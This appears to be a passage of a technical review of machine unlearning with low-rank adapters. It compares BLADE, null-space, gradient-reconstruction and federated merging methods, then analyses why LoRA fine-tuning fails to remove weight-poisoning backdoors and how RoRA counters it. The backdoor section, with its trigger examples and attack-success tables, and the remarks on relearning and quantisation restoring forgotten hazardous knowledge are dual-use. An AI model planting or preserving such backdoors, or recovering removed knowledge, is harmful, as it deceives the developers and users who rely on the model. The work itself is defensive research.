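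The results for IHL with the default initialisation suggest that something else differed too. At rank 32, with a learning rate of 10^−4, Cha and colleagues got −7.9 after five epochs with no loss of utility. Xiao and colleagues included those settings in their grid, yet their best score was −16.6, almost the same as before unlearning. A narrow search or a missed peak can't explain this, so the cause is more likely to be in the code or the fine-tuned model, and it may have worsened the results for FILA and VILA as well. The doubled adapter scale is one possible cause for those two. FILA starts with large components of W, so counting them twice would distort the model badly unless the code corrected for it.

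The WMDP results also conflict. With GD and VILA, Kim and colleagues got 37% on biosecurity and 43% on cybersecurity, while Xiao and colleagues got 49.3% and 26.9%. The averages are close, but the first model forgot mainly biosecurity and the second mainly cybersecurity.

Each team's method has the best average in that team's own tables. When scores are compared across the papers, ReGLU falls behind both VILA and FILA. It averages −2.4 on Llama with IHL, while the scores Kim and colleagues had already published average −0.6 for VILA and −1.6 for FILA. But the papers used different original and retrained models, so this comparison doesn't show that ReGLU is worse.

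The papers agree that FILA and VILA both beat the default initialisation on both models when used with IHL on the two larger forget sets, but they differ on which method is better and by how much. ReGLU's lead over them comes from one set of experiments, which weren't repeated with different seeds and in which the baselines forgot much less than other teams had reported. Ranking the three methods would require testing them with the same codebase and fine-tuned model, the same number of trials for each, and several seeds.

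## Protecting retained knowledge during training: constraints, null spaces and reconstructed gradients

Even a well-chosen initialisation doesn't constrain an adapter for long, so several newer methods control the training instead. They limit the loss of performance on the retain set, block changes that would affect how the model handles retained text, or try to recover the part of the gradient that an adapter misses.

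### A limit on the retain loss

The usual objective gives the retain loss a fixed weight, λ, which the developer has to guess in advance. *BLADE*, published in August 2026 by Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, sets a limit on the retain loss and raises λ whenever the model exceeds it. Each round begins with a repair, which is three steps of ordinary training on the retain set. A single forgetting step follows. Let e be the current retain loss minus the limit. The forgetting step lowers

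L_forget + λe + (ρ/2) · max(0, e)²

and λ then changes as follows:

if e is positive, λ rises by ρe

otherwise, λ falls by 0.1 · ρ|e|

In the experiments, ρ is 0.1, λ starts at 1, and the limit is a multiple of the starting retain loss. On MUSE that multiple is 3.2, so a starting loss of 0.5 gives a limit of 1.6. If the retain loss reaches 2.0, e is 0.4 and λ rises from 1 to 1.04. If the loss later drops to 1.2, which is 0.4 below the limit, λ falls by only 0.004. The added protection therefore wears off, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call it permanent. It does so ten times more slowly than it builds up, which should stop training from alternating between damaging retained knowledge and repairing it.

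With these settings, the limit matters less than the description suggests. The term λe contains the whole retain loss, so it keeps training the model on the retain set even when the loss is far below the limit, as gradient difference (GD) does with a retain weight of 1. The violation in the example raises that weight by 4%, so doubling it would take 25 such violations.

The forgetting loss is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. For each token of a forget-set text, the loss is

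max(0, 0.7 · log V − entropy)

Once the entropy reaches 70% of its maximum, the loss and its gradient are zero, so that token no longer contributes to training. For Llama-2, with a vocabulary of 32,000, this is as uncertain as a choice among about 1,400 equally likely tokens. A model retrained without the text would be far less uncertain, because it could still predict ordinary grammar. The loss therefore pushes uncertainty well above the retrained model's level, and BLADE's answers to questions about forgotten material are sometimes not language at all. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues prefer such output to a plausible wrong answer, which could mislead a user.

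They tested BLADE on TOFU, MUSE and KnowUndo, a benchmark of copyrighted and private text. None of the baselines used adapters. This is how Llama-3.2-1B scored after forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Model utility | Probability, forget set | ROUGE-L, forget set | Composite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| GD | 0.435 | 0.047 | 0.339 | 0.617 |
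| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.590 |
| PDU | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.797 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

PDU, an earlier method, also treats retention as a constraint, but its λ can fall as fast as it rises. The composite score is the harmonic mean of utility, one minus the probability and one minus ROUGE-L. A model scores higher if it knows less than the retrained one, so the retrained model scores well below BLADE. The paper doesn't report forget quality. On a composite version of the MUSE privacy score, BLADE scored between +50 and +88, far outside the −5 to +5 range that Lee and colleagues accept.

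The retention results are more convincing. BLADE matched the retrained model's utility on TOFU. On MUSE News, PDU had a slightly better composite score than BLADE (0.577 against 0.544), but it fell to 0.02 after the second of four successive unlearning requests, while BLADE stayed above 0.52 throughout.

### Does the constraint or the low rank protect the model?

BLADE uses adapters mainly to limit how far the weights drift, rather than to make training more efficient. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that a low-rank update can express only a limited set of changes, so the weights stay close to their original values even when the forgetting gradient is strong. They tested this on MUSE Books with Llama-2-7B, changing one part of the method at a time. The scores are percentages from a single seed, except for the retrained model.

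| Version | Knowledge, forget set | Verbatim, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 30.3 | 14.5 | 68.7 |
| Full BLADE | 11.0 | 0.0 | 65.8 |
| All weights trained | 0.2 | 0.0 | 30.6 |
| λ and ρ set to zero | 0.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| No repair steps | 7.2 | 0.0 | 63.1 |
| Gradient ascent as forgetting loss | 0.6 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| NPO as forgetting loss | 45.7 | 99.7 | 66.2 |

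With the same loss function and constraint, training all the weights erased more than half of the model's retained knowledge. This result is some of the best evidence that low rank can help, though it is the opposite of the GPT-Neo result, where full-parameter GD did less harm than GD with an adapter.

The learning rate weakens the comparison between the adapter and full-parameter training. If only the parameterisation changed, as the description of the test implies, the full-parameter run used the adapter's rate of 3 × 10^−5. Thinking Machines found that full-parameter training works best at about a tenth of LoRA's rate, so this run's steps may have been far too large. A search over learning rates for both versions would show whether this explains the result.

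Low rank is not enough to protect retained knowledge, because it limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change but not how far it can move along them. The version with gradient ascent and the version with λ and ρ set to zero both used adapters, and both destroyed more retained knowledge than full-parameter training did.

The row with λ and ρ at zero doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive limit either, because it removes the retain loss from the forgetting step. The comparison still needs a run with λ fixed at 1, which would be ordinary GD with the entropy loss and the repair steps, and might do nearly as well.

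The repair steps made little difference here, probably because they move the adapter much less than the forgetting step does. They use plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 2 × 10^−4 and gradients clipped to length 1, so three of them move the adapter by at most 0.0006. The forgetting step uses Adam, which moves most weights by roughly the learning rate. By a rough calculation, that adds up to a distance of between 0.1 and 0.2 over an adapter with tens of millions of weights. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues say that the repair runs at the faster rate, but rates for the two optimisers aren't comparable. However, they report that the repair steps consistently helped on MUSE News.

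BLADE needed 19 GB of memory on MUSE, compared with 40 to 79 GB for the baselines, but took somewhat longer than any of them. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues cite LoKU and VILA but did not run either, so there is no direct comparison between BLADE and a Fisher-weighted initialisation.

*SAUL* (2026) puts the constraint on forgetting instead. It trains on the retain set throughout and applies the forgetting update only while the model fails its forgetting target. The developer must therefore decide how much forgetting is enough, whereas BLADE's user decides how much damage is tolerable.

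### Null spaces: changes that retained text cannot trigger

A limit on the retain loss acts after damage to retained knowledge has begun to appear. Null-space methods try to prevent that damage by allowing only weight changes that leave a layer's output unchanged for the inputs it receives from retained text.

Take a layer whose output is a pair of numbers, and suppose that every retained text produces a multiple of (1, 1). An adapter placed after the layer multiplies its output by a matrix U. At first U is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Now add this change to it:

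E = [−1, 1; 1, −1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying E by (1, 1) gives (0, 0), so the adapter still returns every retained output untouched. But a forget-set output of (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). The rows of E lie in the null space of the retained outputs, meaning that they are perpendicular to all of them. E also has rank 1, so a low-rank adapter could learn it.

In this example, no permitted change can affect a forget-set text that produces (2, 2), because the layer represents that text along the same direction as the retained texts.

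Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this to language models in their November paper, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*. They put such adapters after the feed-forward blocks of six or seven middle layers. They then collected the retained outputs as the columns of a matrix H and computed the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. The eigenvalue of each direction is the total squared size of the retained outputs along it. Real text rarely leaves a direction entirely unused, so they permitted changes along every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01. The permitted changes have the form EN, where E is a matrix and N is the projection onto those directions. Their total effect on the sampled retained outputs is at most 0.1 times the size of the change.

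The method has two versions. UUE solves for a full matrix in one calculation, while UUE-L trains a low-rank change, QPN, where Q and P are thin matrices like the B and A of a standard adapter. Q starts at zero, so the first step is limited to a few random directions, as in standard LoRA.

Both versions use the same forgetting loss. For each forget-set token, Wang and colleagues first search for a small vector that would make the original answer more likely if added to the layer's output. They then train the adapter to output the negative of that vector. Unlike the gradient-ascent objective, this squared-error loss has a minimum, but its target is not based on what a retrained model would compute.

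On TOFU, the two versions scored as follows:

| Model | Authors forgotten | Version | Forget quality | ROUGE-L, forget set | ROUGE-L, retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-1.5B | 1% | UUE | 0.054 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Phi-1.5B | 1% | UUE-L | 0.042 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Phi-1.5B | 5% | UUE | 2.6 × 10^−7 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Phi-1.5B | 5% | UUE-L | 1.0 × 10^−7 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1% | UUE | 0.027 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
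| Llama-2-7B | 1% | UUE-L | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5% | UUE | 4.5 × 10^−8 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5% | UUE-L | 6.2 × 10^−8 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The original models scored 0.93 (Phi) and 0.98 (Llama) on the retain set. In every setting, both versions had better forget quality than all the baselines, which included GD, NPO and RMU. RMU pushes a model's internal representations of forget-set text towards random vectors. Wang and colleagues say the baselines fine-tune the original model, but don't say whether they update every weight. They cite LoKU and ReGLU but did not run them.

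LoKU's published scores allow a rough comparison with UUE-L. When Phi was trained to forget 1% of the authors, LoKU at rank 32 had a forget quality of 0.031 and a retain-set ROUGE-L of 0.71. UUE-L had about the same forget quality and a retain-set ROUGE-L of 0.92. With 5% of the authors, LoKU's best runs on both models had a much higher forget quality than UUE-L.

At 5% on Phi, UUE-L's forget-set ROUGE-L (0.44) almost equals the retrained model's (0.43), yet its forget quality is 10^−7. Its answers overlap with the correct ones about as much as they should, but the probabilities it assigns to right and wrong answers still differ from those of a model that was never trained on the authors.

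UUE-L protected retained knowledge less well on WMDP. It lowered Zephyr-7B's average WMDP accuracy from 54.5% to 34.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity from 60.8% to 49.3%. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy slightly less, to 35.6%, and lowered accuracy on those MMLU subjects more, to 42.4%.

Wang and colleagues separate the effect of the constraint from that of low rank better than BLADE does, because they ran both the dense and low-rank versions with and without the projection. Removing the projection from either version substantially reduced model utility and retain-set ROUGE-L, and also lowered forget quality. With the projection, the two versions scored nearly the same. In this test, on Phi with 1% of the authors, the null space therefore protected the retained knowledge, and low rank neither replaced that protection nor interfered with it.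 The two versions are also optimised differently, which slightly weakens the comparison.

The low-rank version also saved little time, because most of the run is spent finding the null space and constructing the targets. In UUE, the final calculation that the low-rank version replaces takes only 5.5% of the run time.

### Which retained text defines the null space

A null space protects only the knowledge that the developer's sample covers. When Wang and colleagues included far fewer general texts in the sample, utility and retain-set scores got worse while forgetting stayed the same.

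Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, argues that null spaces computed from generic text protect trivia and common coding but not legitimate science close to the dangerous material. That would fit the losses on neighbouring MMLU subjects. Ronchetti instead builds the protected space from harmless questions that match the hazardous ones in vocabulary and topic.

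The adapter here is ordinary LoRA with a filter in front of it. If P projects onto the permitted input directions, the layer computes

output = Wx + (α/r) · BAPx

so the adapter never receives the protected part of x. ReGLU's orthogonality penalty, which Xiao and colleagues place on the directions an adapter writes to, leaves the inputs free and can only discourage a change.

Ronchetti found that such a filter leaves plenty of room for forgetting. On average over four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, 8% of the dimensions held 95% of the squared size of the harmless inputs to the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. Raising the share to 99% still left between 27% and 73% of the dimensions free. The guarantee of "zero parameter perturbation" applies only to the protected part, and at the 95% setting up to 5% of the harmless inputs' squared size still reaches the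 adapter.

The effect on behaviour depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.5-4B's rate of complying with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, but Gemma-3-4B's fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both kept 100% accuracy on the matched harmless questions. Gemma may represent hazardous and harmless questions along more shared directions than Qwen does, which is the (2, 2) problem from the example.

*KUDA* (2026) relaxes the projection because a strict one also blocks updates to forget-set knowledge that shares directions with retained knowledge. A developer can therefore increase forgetting by protecting less. Wang and colleagues found that protection can be loosened too far. Raising their eigenvalue threshold tenfold barely increased forgetting on Phi and lowered retain-set ROUGE-L from 0.92 to 0.91.

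Blocking some directions also doesn't specify what the model should answer. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the same kind of filter with a written refusal for each forget-set question. They explain that the filter is needed because having few trainable weights doesn't ensure that an adapter's directions avoid those that support retained behaviour.

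### Reconstructing the full gradient

An adapter's gradient is incomplete, so *Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) tries to reconstruct the missing part. It uses the adapter only to measure this partial gradient, then updates the model's own weights.

To remove a fact, they generate five paraphrases of the question and compute the adapter's gradient for each. The training label is a false or less confident answer, so an ordinary descent step moves the model away from the fact. They average the five gradients, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the average into an estimate of the full model's gradient. A single step along this estimate completes the unlearning.

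Liu and colleagues trained the decoder on gradients from a smaller model of the same family, using a 3-billion-parameter model for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They computed both the adapter gradient and the true full gradient for 1,000 examples, then trained the decoder to predict the full gradient from the adapter gradient.

With the standard initialisation, the adapter's gradient for a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8 has 32,768 numbers, while the full gradient has 16.8 million. Infinitely many full gradients would produce the same adapter gradient, so no formula can recover the right one. The decoder has to rely on regularities it learned from the smaller model.

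How those regularities transfer is unclear. The two models' gradients have different shapes, and Liu and colleagues don't specify the decoder's architecture or how it handles the difference. Their theorem bounds the error on the large model by three terms: the error on the small model, the difference between the two sets of data, and the difference between the two models' full gradients. The last term makes sense only if the gradients have the same shape, and the theorem doesn't show that it is small.

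The method was tested on four benchmarks, including WMDP and MUSE. Forgetting was measured as the percentage of target questions for which the model no longer gave the original answer, and retention as performance on other tasks.

| Method | WMDP forgetting | WMDP retention | MUSE forgetting | MUSE retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full gradient, one prompt | 82.3 | 90.4 | 79.6 | 89.5 |
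| LoRA, one prompt | 65.7 | 94.7 | 62.0 | 93.1 |
| LoRA, five paraphrases | 71.5 | 94.2 | 69.2 | 92.8 |
| Recover-to-Forget | 86.5 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 94.6 |

Plain LoRA forgot less than the full gradient and retained more, as expected from the fine-tuning literature. Surprisingly, Recover-to-Forget's estimated gradient did better than the real one on both measures, probably because it used five prompts and the full-gradient baseline used one. Paraphrased prompts added 5.8 points to LoRA's forgetting on WMDP and 7.2 on MUSE. If they helped the full gradient equally, it would reach 88.1 on WMDP and 86.8 on MUSE, ahead of Recover-to-Forget. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't compare Recover-to-Forget with FILA or VILA.

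There is no retention constraint that an ablation could test separately from the rank. Raising the rank from 2 to 16 improved forgetting on every benchmark, with most of the gain reached by rank 8 to 12. This would be expected if a larger adapter captures more of the gradient.

Each deletion took 2.9 seconds and used 2.2 GB of memory, compared with 5.8 seconds and 14.5 GB for the full gradient. These figures exclude training the decoder, which needs full gradients from the smaller model but happens only once. The memory figure must also exclude the model itself, since 7 billion weights take about 14 GB in 16-bit precision, and a reconstructed gradient for all of them would take another 14 GB or so. The real saving is therefore probably much smaller than these figures suggest.

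### Merging adapters from several data holders

Sometimes no single developer holds both the forget set and the retain set. In *FIRM*, Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026) consider several clients who can't share their data. Each client trains a rank-16 adapter for either forgetting or retention, then sends the server the resulting weight changes and its Fisher information.

FIRM uses Fisher information after training, whereas FILA uses it before. For each weight, the server averages the forgetting changes, giving more influence to clients for whom that weight is important. It does the same for the retention changes, then adds the two averages. If the server summed the clients' changes instead of averaging them, the merged change could grow with the number of clients. An optional last step shrinks changes to the weights that matter most to the retain clients.

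On Zephyr-7B, FIRM without that last step lowered WMDP biosecurity accuracy from 63.1% to 42.4% and MMLU accuracy from 54.5% to 48.3%. FULM, an earlier merging method based on sums, produced about the same forgetting but lowered MMLU accuracy to 45.9%. The forget clients trained on WMDP's own questions, so the scores give little evidence about related knowledge that the questions don't cover. On TOFU, FIRM kept retain-set ROUGE-L above 94%, but at its strongest setting forget-set ROUGE-L was still 70%.

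Shah and colleagues compared the optional step with making the whole update smaller. In two comparisons at nearly equal forgetting, the step gave MMLU accuracy 0.7 to 1.7 points higher. They did not test FILA, VILA or full-parameter unlearning, and they used only rank 16. Because each entry is weighted separately, the merged change is generally no longer low-rank, so any protection a low-rank bottleneck gives during the clients' training doesn't carry over to the final model.

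## Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning: the spectral account of why LoRA fails to forget

Almost all the methods described so far train on the forget set, which a developer who needs to remove a backdoor usually doesn't have. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain rare word, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. A developer who downloads such a model doesn't know the trigger, but can fine-tune the model on clean data for their own task and hope this overwrites the backdoor. Because the clean data doesn't contain the trigger and the loss doesn't reward forgetting the backdoor, any forgetting is a side effect of the fine-tuning.

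Full-parameter fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor, but LoRA rarely does. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, blamed the small number of trainable weights. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that LoRA fails mainly because its updates are too weak compared with the pretrained weights and point in the wrong directions, rather than because they are low-rank.

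### A weak update against a strong direction

A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. Take a classifier of film reviews with two inputs. The first is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the review is positive. The outputs are scores for the attacker's label ("negative") and the right label ("positive"), and the weights are

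W = diag(10, 1)

The singular values are 10 and 1. A clean positive review is (0, 1), which scores 0 for the attacker's label and 1 for the positive label, so the classifier gets it right. Adding the trigger changes the input to (1, 1) and the scores to 10 and 1, so the classifier outputs the attacker's label.

Suppose that fine-tuning on clean reviews adds the rank-one update diag(0, 2), whose singular value is 2. The clean review now scores 0 against 3, but the triggered one scores 10 against 3. The attack still works because the update leaves the strong direction unchanged.

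A rank-one update is enough to overcome this backdoor. If the developer multiplies the update by any s above 4.5, the right label's score, 1 + 2s, exceeds 10. Another rank-one update, diag(−10, 0), would remove the backdoor outright, but training on clean reviews can't produce it. The first input is always zero in clean reviews, so the gradient for its weights is zero too, even in full-parameter training. Luong and Chen therefore concentrate on making the right answer outweigh the attacker's, which they call task dominance, and this leaves the backdoor in the weights.

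For a linear classifier whose inputs have length 1, they derive a scale beyond which the right label wins:

s* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) · σ_pre / σ_Δ

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and the update. The other three terms are fractions of the largest possible effect. ρ_bd measures how strongly the pretrained weights favour the attacker's label on the triggered input, ρ_cl measures how strongly the update favours the right label on the clean input, and ρ_tr measures how much the trigger changes the update's effect. In the example, after scaling the inputs to length 1, the three fractions are 0.45, 0.71 and 0.21, which gives 0.45/0.5 × 10/2 = 4.5.

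The published proof contains a repairable error. It requires ρ_bd to be an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, but the stated assumption makes it a lower limit. In the example, a ρ_bd of 0.1 would satisfy that assumption and give a threshold of 1, where the attack still succeeds.

Luong and Chen then measured real adapters. In BERT and RoBERTa, two older text models, the update's largest singular value was far below that of the pretrained weights in every layer. The update's leading direction also overlapped slightly with the strongest pretrained directions, which they regard as a sign that LoRA relearns poisoned features. This is weak evidence, because some overlap would occur by chance. In a layer of width 1,024, a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with the closest of 32 fixed directions. They report no estimates of the three ρ values, so readers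 can't check whether the backdoors disappear at the predicted scale.

They also suggest that LoRA learns little because the poisoned model can already do the task. That doesn't fit LLaMA, which got only 51% of film reviews right before it was fine-tuned on them, about the same as guessing. LoRA raised its accuracy to 96%, and the attack still succeeded every time.

### The three parts of RoRA

Luong and Chen's method, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), tries to raise ρ_cl, lower ρ_tr and strengthen the update. To raise ρ_cl, it randomly switches off some of the pretrained weights, usually a tenth, at each training step:

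W_train = Dropout(W_pre) + (α/r) · BA

The adapter can't rely fully on the pretrained weights, so it has to learn more of the task itself. After training, all the pretrained weights are used again.

To lower ρ_tr, RoRA penalises overlap between the adapter and the pretrained directions. If the SVD of the pretrained matrix is W_pre = UΣVᵀ, the training loss becomes

L_task + λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²)

with λ usually set to 10. The penalty covers both the input directions that the adapter responds to and the output directions that it writes to. It takes them from the weights, whereas the orthogonality penalty that Xiao and colleagues use in ReGLU takes them from the model's outputs on the retain set.

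As written, this formula doesn't single out any directions. If W_pre is square and U and V contain all its singular directions, multiplying by them only rotates B and A, so the penalty equals ‖B‖² + ‖A‖². This is ordinary weight decay, which weakens the update. To do what Luong and Chen describe, the penalty would have to use only the leading columns of U and V, and they don't say how many.

The last part comes after training. In each of the top three layers, RoRA replaces the factor α/r with

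s = σ_pre / σ_Δ

so that the update's largest singular value matches that of the pretrained weights. In the example, s is 5 and the triggered review scores 10 against 11, just enough for the right label to win. The rule assumes that ρ_cl − ρ_tr is close to 1.

### Attack success and clean accuracy

Luong and Chen tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA on three classification tasks. The attacker had trained each model on a dataset similar but not identical to the developer's, using either a rare word or a fixed sentence as the trigger. Before fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The adapters had rank 16 for LLaMA and rank 8 for the other two models.

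These are the results on SST-2, the film-review task. Each cell gives clean accuracy (%), then attack success (the % of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label).

| Model | Trigger | All weights | LoRA | RoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Word | 93.1 / 77.6 | 92.0 / 99.7 | 92.5 / 7.5 |
| BERT | Sentence | 92.5 / 68.2 | 92.5 / 100.0 | 91.7 / 10.5 |
| RoBERTa | Word | 95.4 / 13.8 | 95.7 / 99.7 | 96.0 / 6.5 |
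| RoBERTa | Sentence | 95.6 / 9.4 | 95.7 / 87.1 | 95.8 / 17.1 |
| LLaMA | Word | 92.2 / 33.7 | 95.9 / 100.0 | 93.7 / 2.3 |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 94.0 / 14.2 | 96.1 / 100.0 | 94.3 / 11.9 |

RoRA removed most of the backdoor's effect in every row and beat full-parameter fine-tuning in all but one. Some of the remaining attack success is ordinary error, since a model with 96% accuracy would mislabel some of these reviews even without a trigger. On CR, a set of customer reviews, RoRA reduced attack success to between 1.5% and 10.2%, while LoRA left it between 84% and 100%. Full-parameter fine-tuning was unreliable there, leaving LLaMA's backdoors more than 90% effective.

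On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, full-parameter fine-tuning left attack success at 98% or more on every model. RoRA reduced it to about 5% for the word trigger on BERT and RoBERTa, but only to 60% and 75% for the sentence trigger. These figures may not measure backdoors at all, because the attacker's label is 0, which in CoLA normally means "unacceptable", and adding a stray word to a grammatical sentence makes it unacceptable. A model could therefore show near 100% attack success by labelling the sentences correctly. Neither Luong and Chen nor Zhao and colleagues report how often a model without a backdoor gives that label.

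The comparison also favours RoRA because Luong and Chen copied the LoRA and full-parameter results from Zhao and colleagues, but report the best of several runs for RoRA. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell which run or dropout rate was best. With LLaMA and the word trigger, a dropout rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1 left attack success at 54%.

They also left out a third kind of trigger that Zhao and colleagues had tested, a particular sentence structure. With that trigger, LoRA's disadvantage on SST-2 was much smaller. Attack success was 71% to 79% after LoRA and 47% to 68% after full-parameter fine-tuning.

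### Which parts of RoRA matter

The ablation on SST-2 gives attack success (%) with the dropout and the penalty each added to LoRA separately:

| Model | Trigger | LoRA | Dropout only | Penalty only | All three parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | Word | 99.7 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.5 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 87.1 | 65.7 | 93.8 | 17.1 |
| LLaMA | Word | 100.0 | 23.0 | 77.5 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 100.0 | 12.8 | 98.4 | 11.9 |

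Dropout accounts for most of the effect. The penalty alone was nearly useless against the sentence trigger. No run used rescaling alone, or dropout and the penalty without rescaling, so the ablation can't show how much a stronger update contributes.

In a separate test, Luong and Chen varied strength directly by multiplying a trained LoRA update for LLaMA by larger and larger factors. Attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as the theory predicts. At a factor of 128, clean accuracy fell too. RoRA's update needed much less scaling.

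### Strength, rank and initialisation

The scaling test is good evidence that low rank doesn't make forgetting impossible, because multiplying an update by a constant leaves its rank unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also found that, of the training settings they varied, only the learning rate clearly affected whether backdoors survived. That fits both an explanation based on strength and the suspicion that a low learning rate held back LoRA in the GPT-Neo experiments.

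It is harder to explain why full-parameter fine-tuning forgets more. Luong and Chen compare LoRA's updates with the pretrained weights, but not with full-parameter updates. Xie and Alanwar (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Intruder Threshold*, using ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated the threshold strength at which an added direction becomes one of a layer's leading singular directions. Full-parameter training spread its change over roughly 350 to 390 directions, and the strongest was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to reach the threshold. LoRA concentrated a comparable amount of change in a few directions, some of which passed it.

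By this measure full-parameter updates are weaker, yet they remove backdoors better. They probably work differently, through many small changes across a layer, and a rank-8 adapter can't spread its changes that widely. Low rank may therefore prevent an adapter from forgetting the way full-parameter training does, although RoRA shows that a few strong directions can sometimes achieve the same result. Xie and Alanwar didn't study backdoors, so confirming this would require measuring both kinds of update on the same poisoned model.

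Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that the number of trainable parameters matters. They compared two versions of P-tuning, which trains artificial prompt vectors instead of changing the model's weights. On RoBERTa, the average attack success rate was 59% for the version with more trainable parameters and 90% for the version with fewer.

The results on initialisation are mixed. Luong and Chen tested PiSSA, which initialises the adapter from the largest components of W, much as FILA does. For BERT with the word trigger on SST-2, attack success was 43%, well below LoRA's 99.7%. For LLaMA it was 99% or more with both triggers. So a large, non-random initialisation doesn't reliably solve the problem. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that changing the random seed of a standard adapter did not change the structure of its update, which suggests that the particular random initialisation isn't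 the cause either, though the test did not include non-random ones.

PiSSA and RoRA also conflict, because PiSSA starts the adapter in the strongest pretrained directions and RoRA's penalty pushes it away from them. When Luong and Chen combined the two in LLaMA on customer reviews, attack success was still 67% for the word trigger and 94% for the sentence trigger, compared with 4% and 10% for RoRA on a standard adapter.

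### Unlearning with an explicit forget loss

With a forget set, the model now trains on the inputs whose effect it should lose. In the two-input example, triggered reviews would give the first column of W a gradient, and training could learn diag(−10, 0) directly. An adapter can't cancel a pretrained component while staying perpendicular to it, so RoRA's penalty would discourage this update, which lies exactly along W's strongest direction.

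Weak updates could still explain why forgetting starts slowly, and FILA's large starting values may help for that reason. But weak updates don't explain the damage on GPT-Neo, where several adapters overshot the forgetting threshold and so ended with updates that were, if anything, too strong.

Strengthening an adapter also increases the risk of damaging other knowledge the model needs to keep. Xie and Alanwar scaled up a rank-256 adapter they had trained on mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 7.2 at the normal scale, 13.7 at twice that scale and 15,562 at four times. Raising the learning rate can have a similar effect. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, a rank-8 adapter usually preserved more of RoBERTa's language modelling than full-parameter training did, but it preserved less at high learning rates. Luong and Chen measured accuracy only on the task they were training,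 so they can't tell whether RoRA's rescaling damages anything else.

Rank does seem to matter when training uses a forget loss. *LUNE* tested ranks from 2 to 32 on four datasets and found that higher ranks generally improved both forgetting and general ability, with most of the improvement coming between ranks 2 and 16. Liu and colleagues also got stronger forgetting from higher ranks. These results don't rule out the spectral explanation, because a higher rank can change an update's strength as well as the number of its directions.

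Full-parameter unlearning provides another test of whether singular values matter. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, kept the usual forget losses but changed how the optimiser uses the gradient. If the gradient's SVD is G = UΣVᵀ, their ideal step is

−ηUVᵀ

which gives every direction in the gradient the same strength. A gradient of diag(6, 1) would produce a step proportional to diag(1, 1). In practice they approximate this step, because an SVD of every layer at every step would take too long.

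On Zephyr-7B with gradient difference, this made the model forget slightly more than ordinary optimisers did (WMDP biosecurity accuracy was 27.9% rather than 29.2%) and keep more general knowledge (MMLU was 50.8% rather than 45.3%). Singular values therefore matter with an explicit forget loss too, but here evening them out helped, whereas RoRA scales up the whole update until its largest singular value matches that of W. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight non-zero singular values, so it can't reproduce such an even update across a whole layer. Choi and colleagues report no experiments with LoRA.

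The directions also differ once there is a forget loss. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B changed the model's internal activations most along the few directions in which activations on the forget set already varied most. Although these are directions in activations rather than singular directions of the weights, the result suggests that a forget loss can reach a model's dominant features without RoRA's help. When an attacker retrained the model on part of the forgotten material, more than 90% of the change along those directions often disappeared.

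## Whether low-rank forgetting survives compression and further training

Forgotten material can come back through compression as well as retraining. Companies often compress a language model before deploying it by quantisation, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory it needs to about a quarter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind NPO, found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning. They used full-parameter training and losses with a retain term. At full precision, their models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but at 4 bits they kept 83%.

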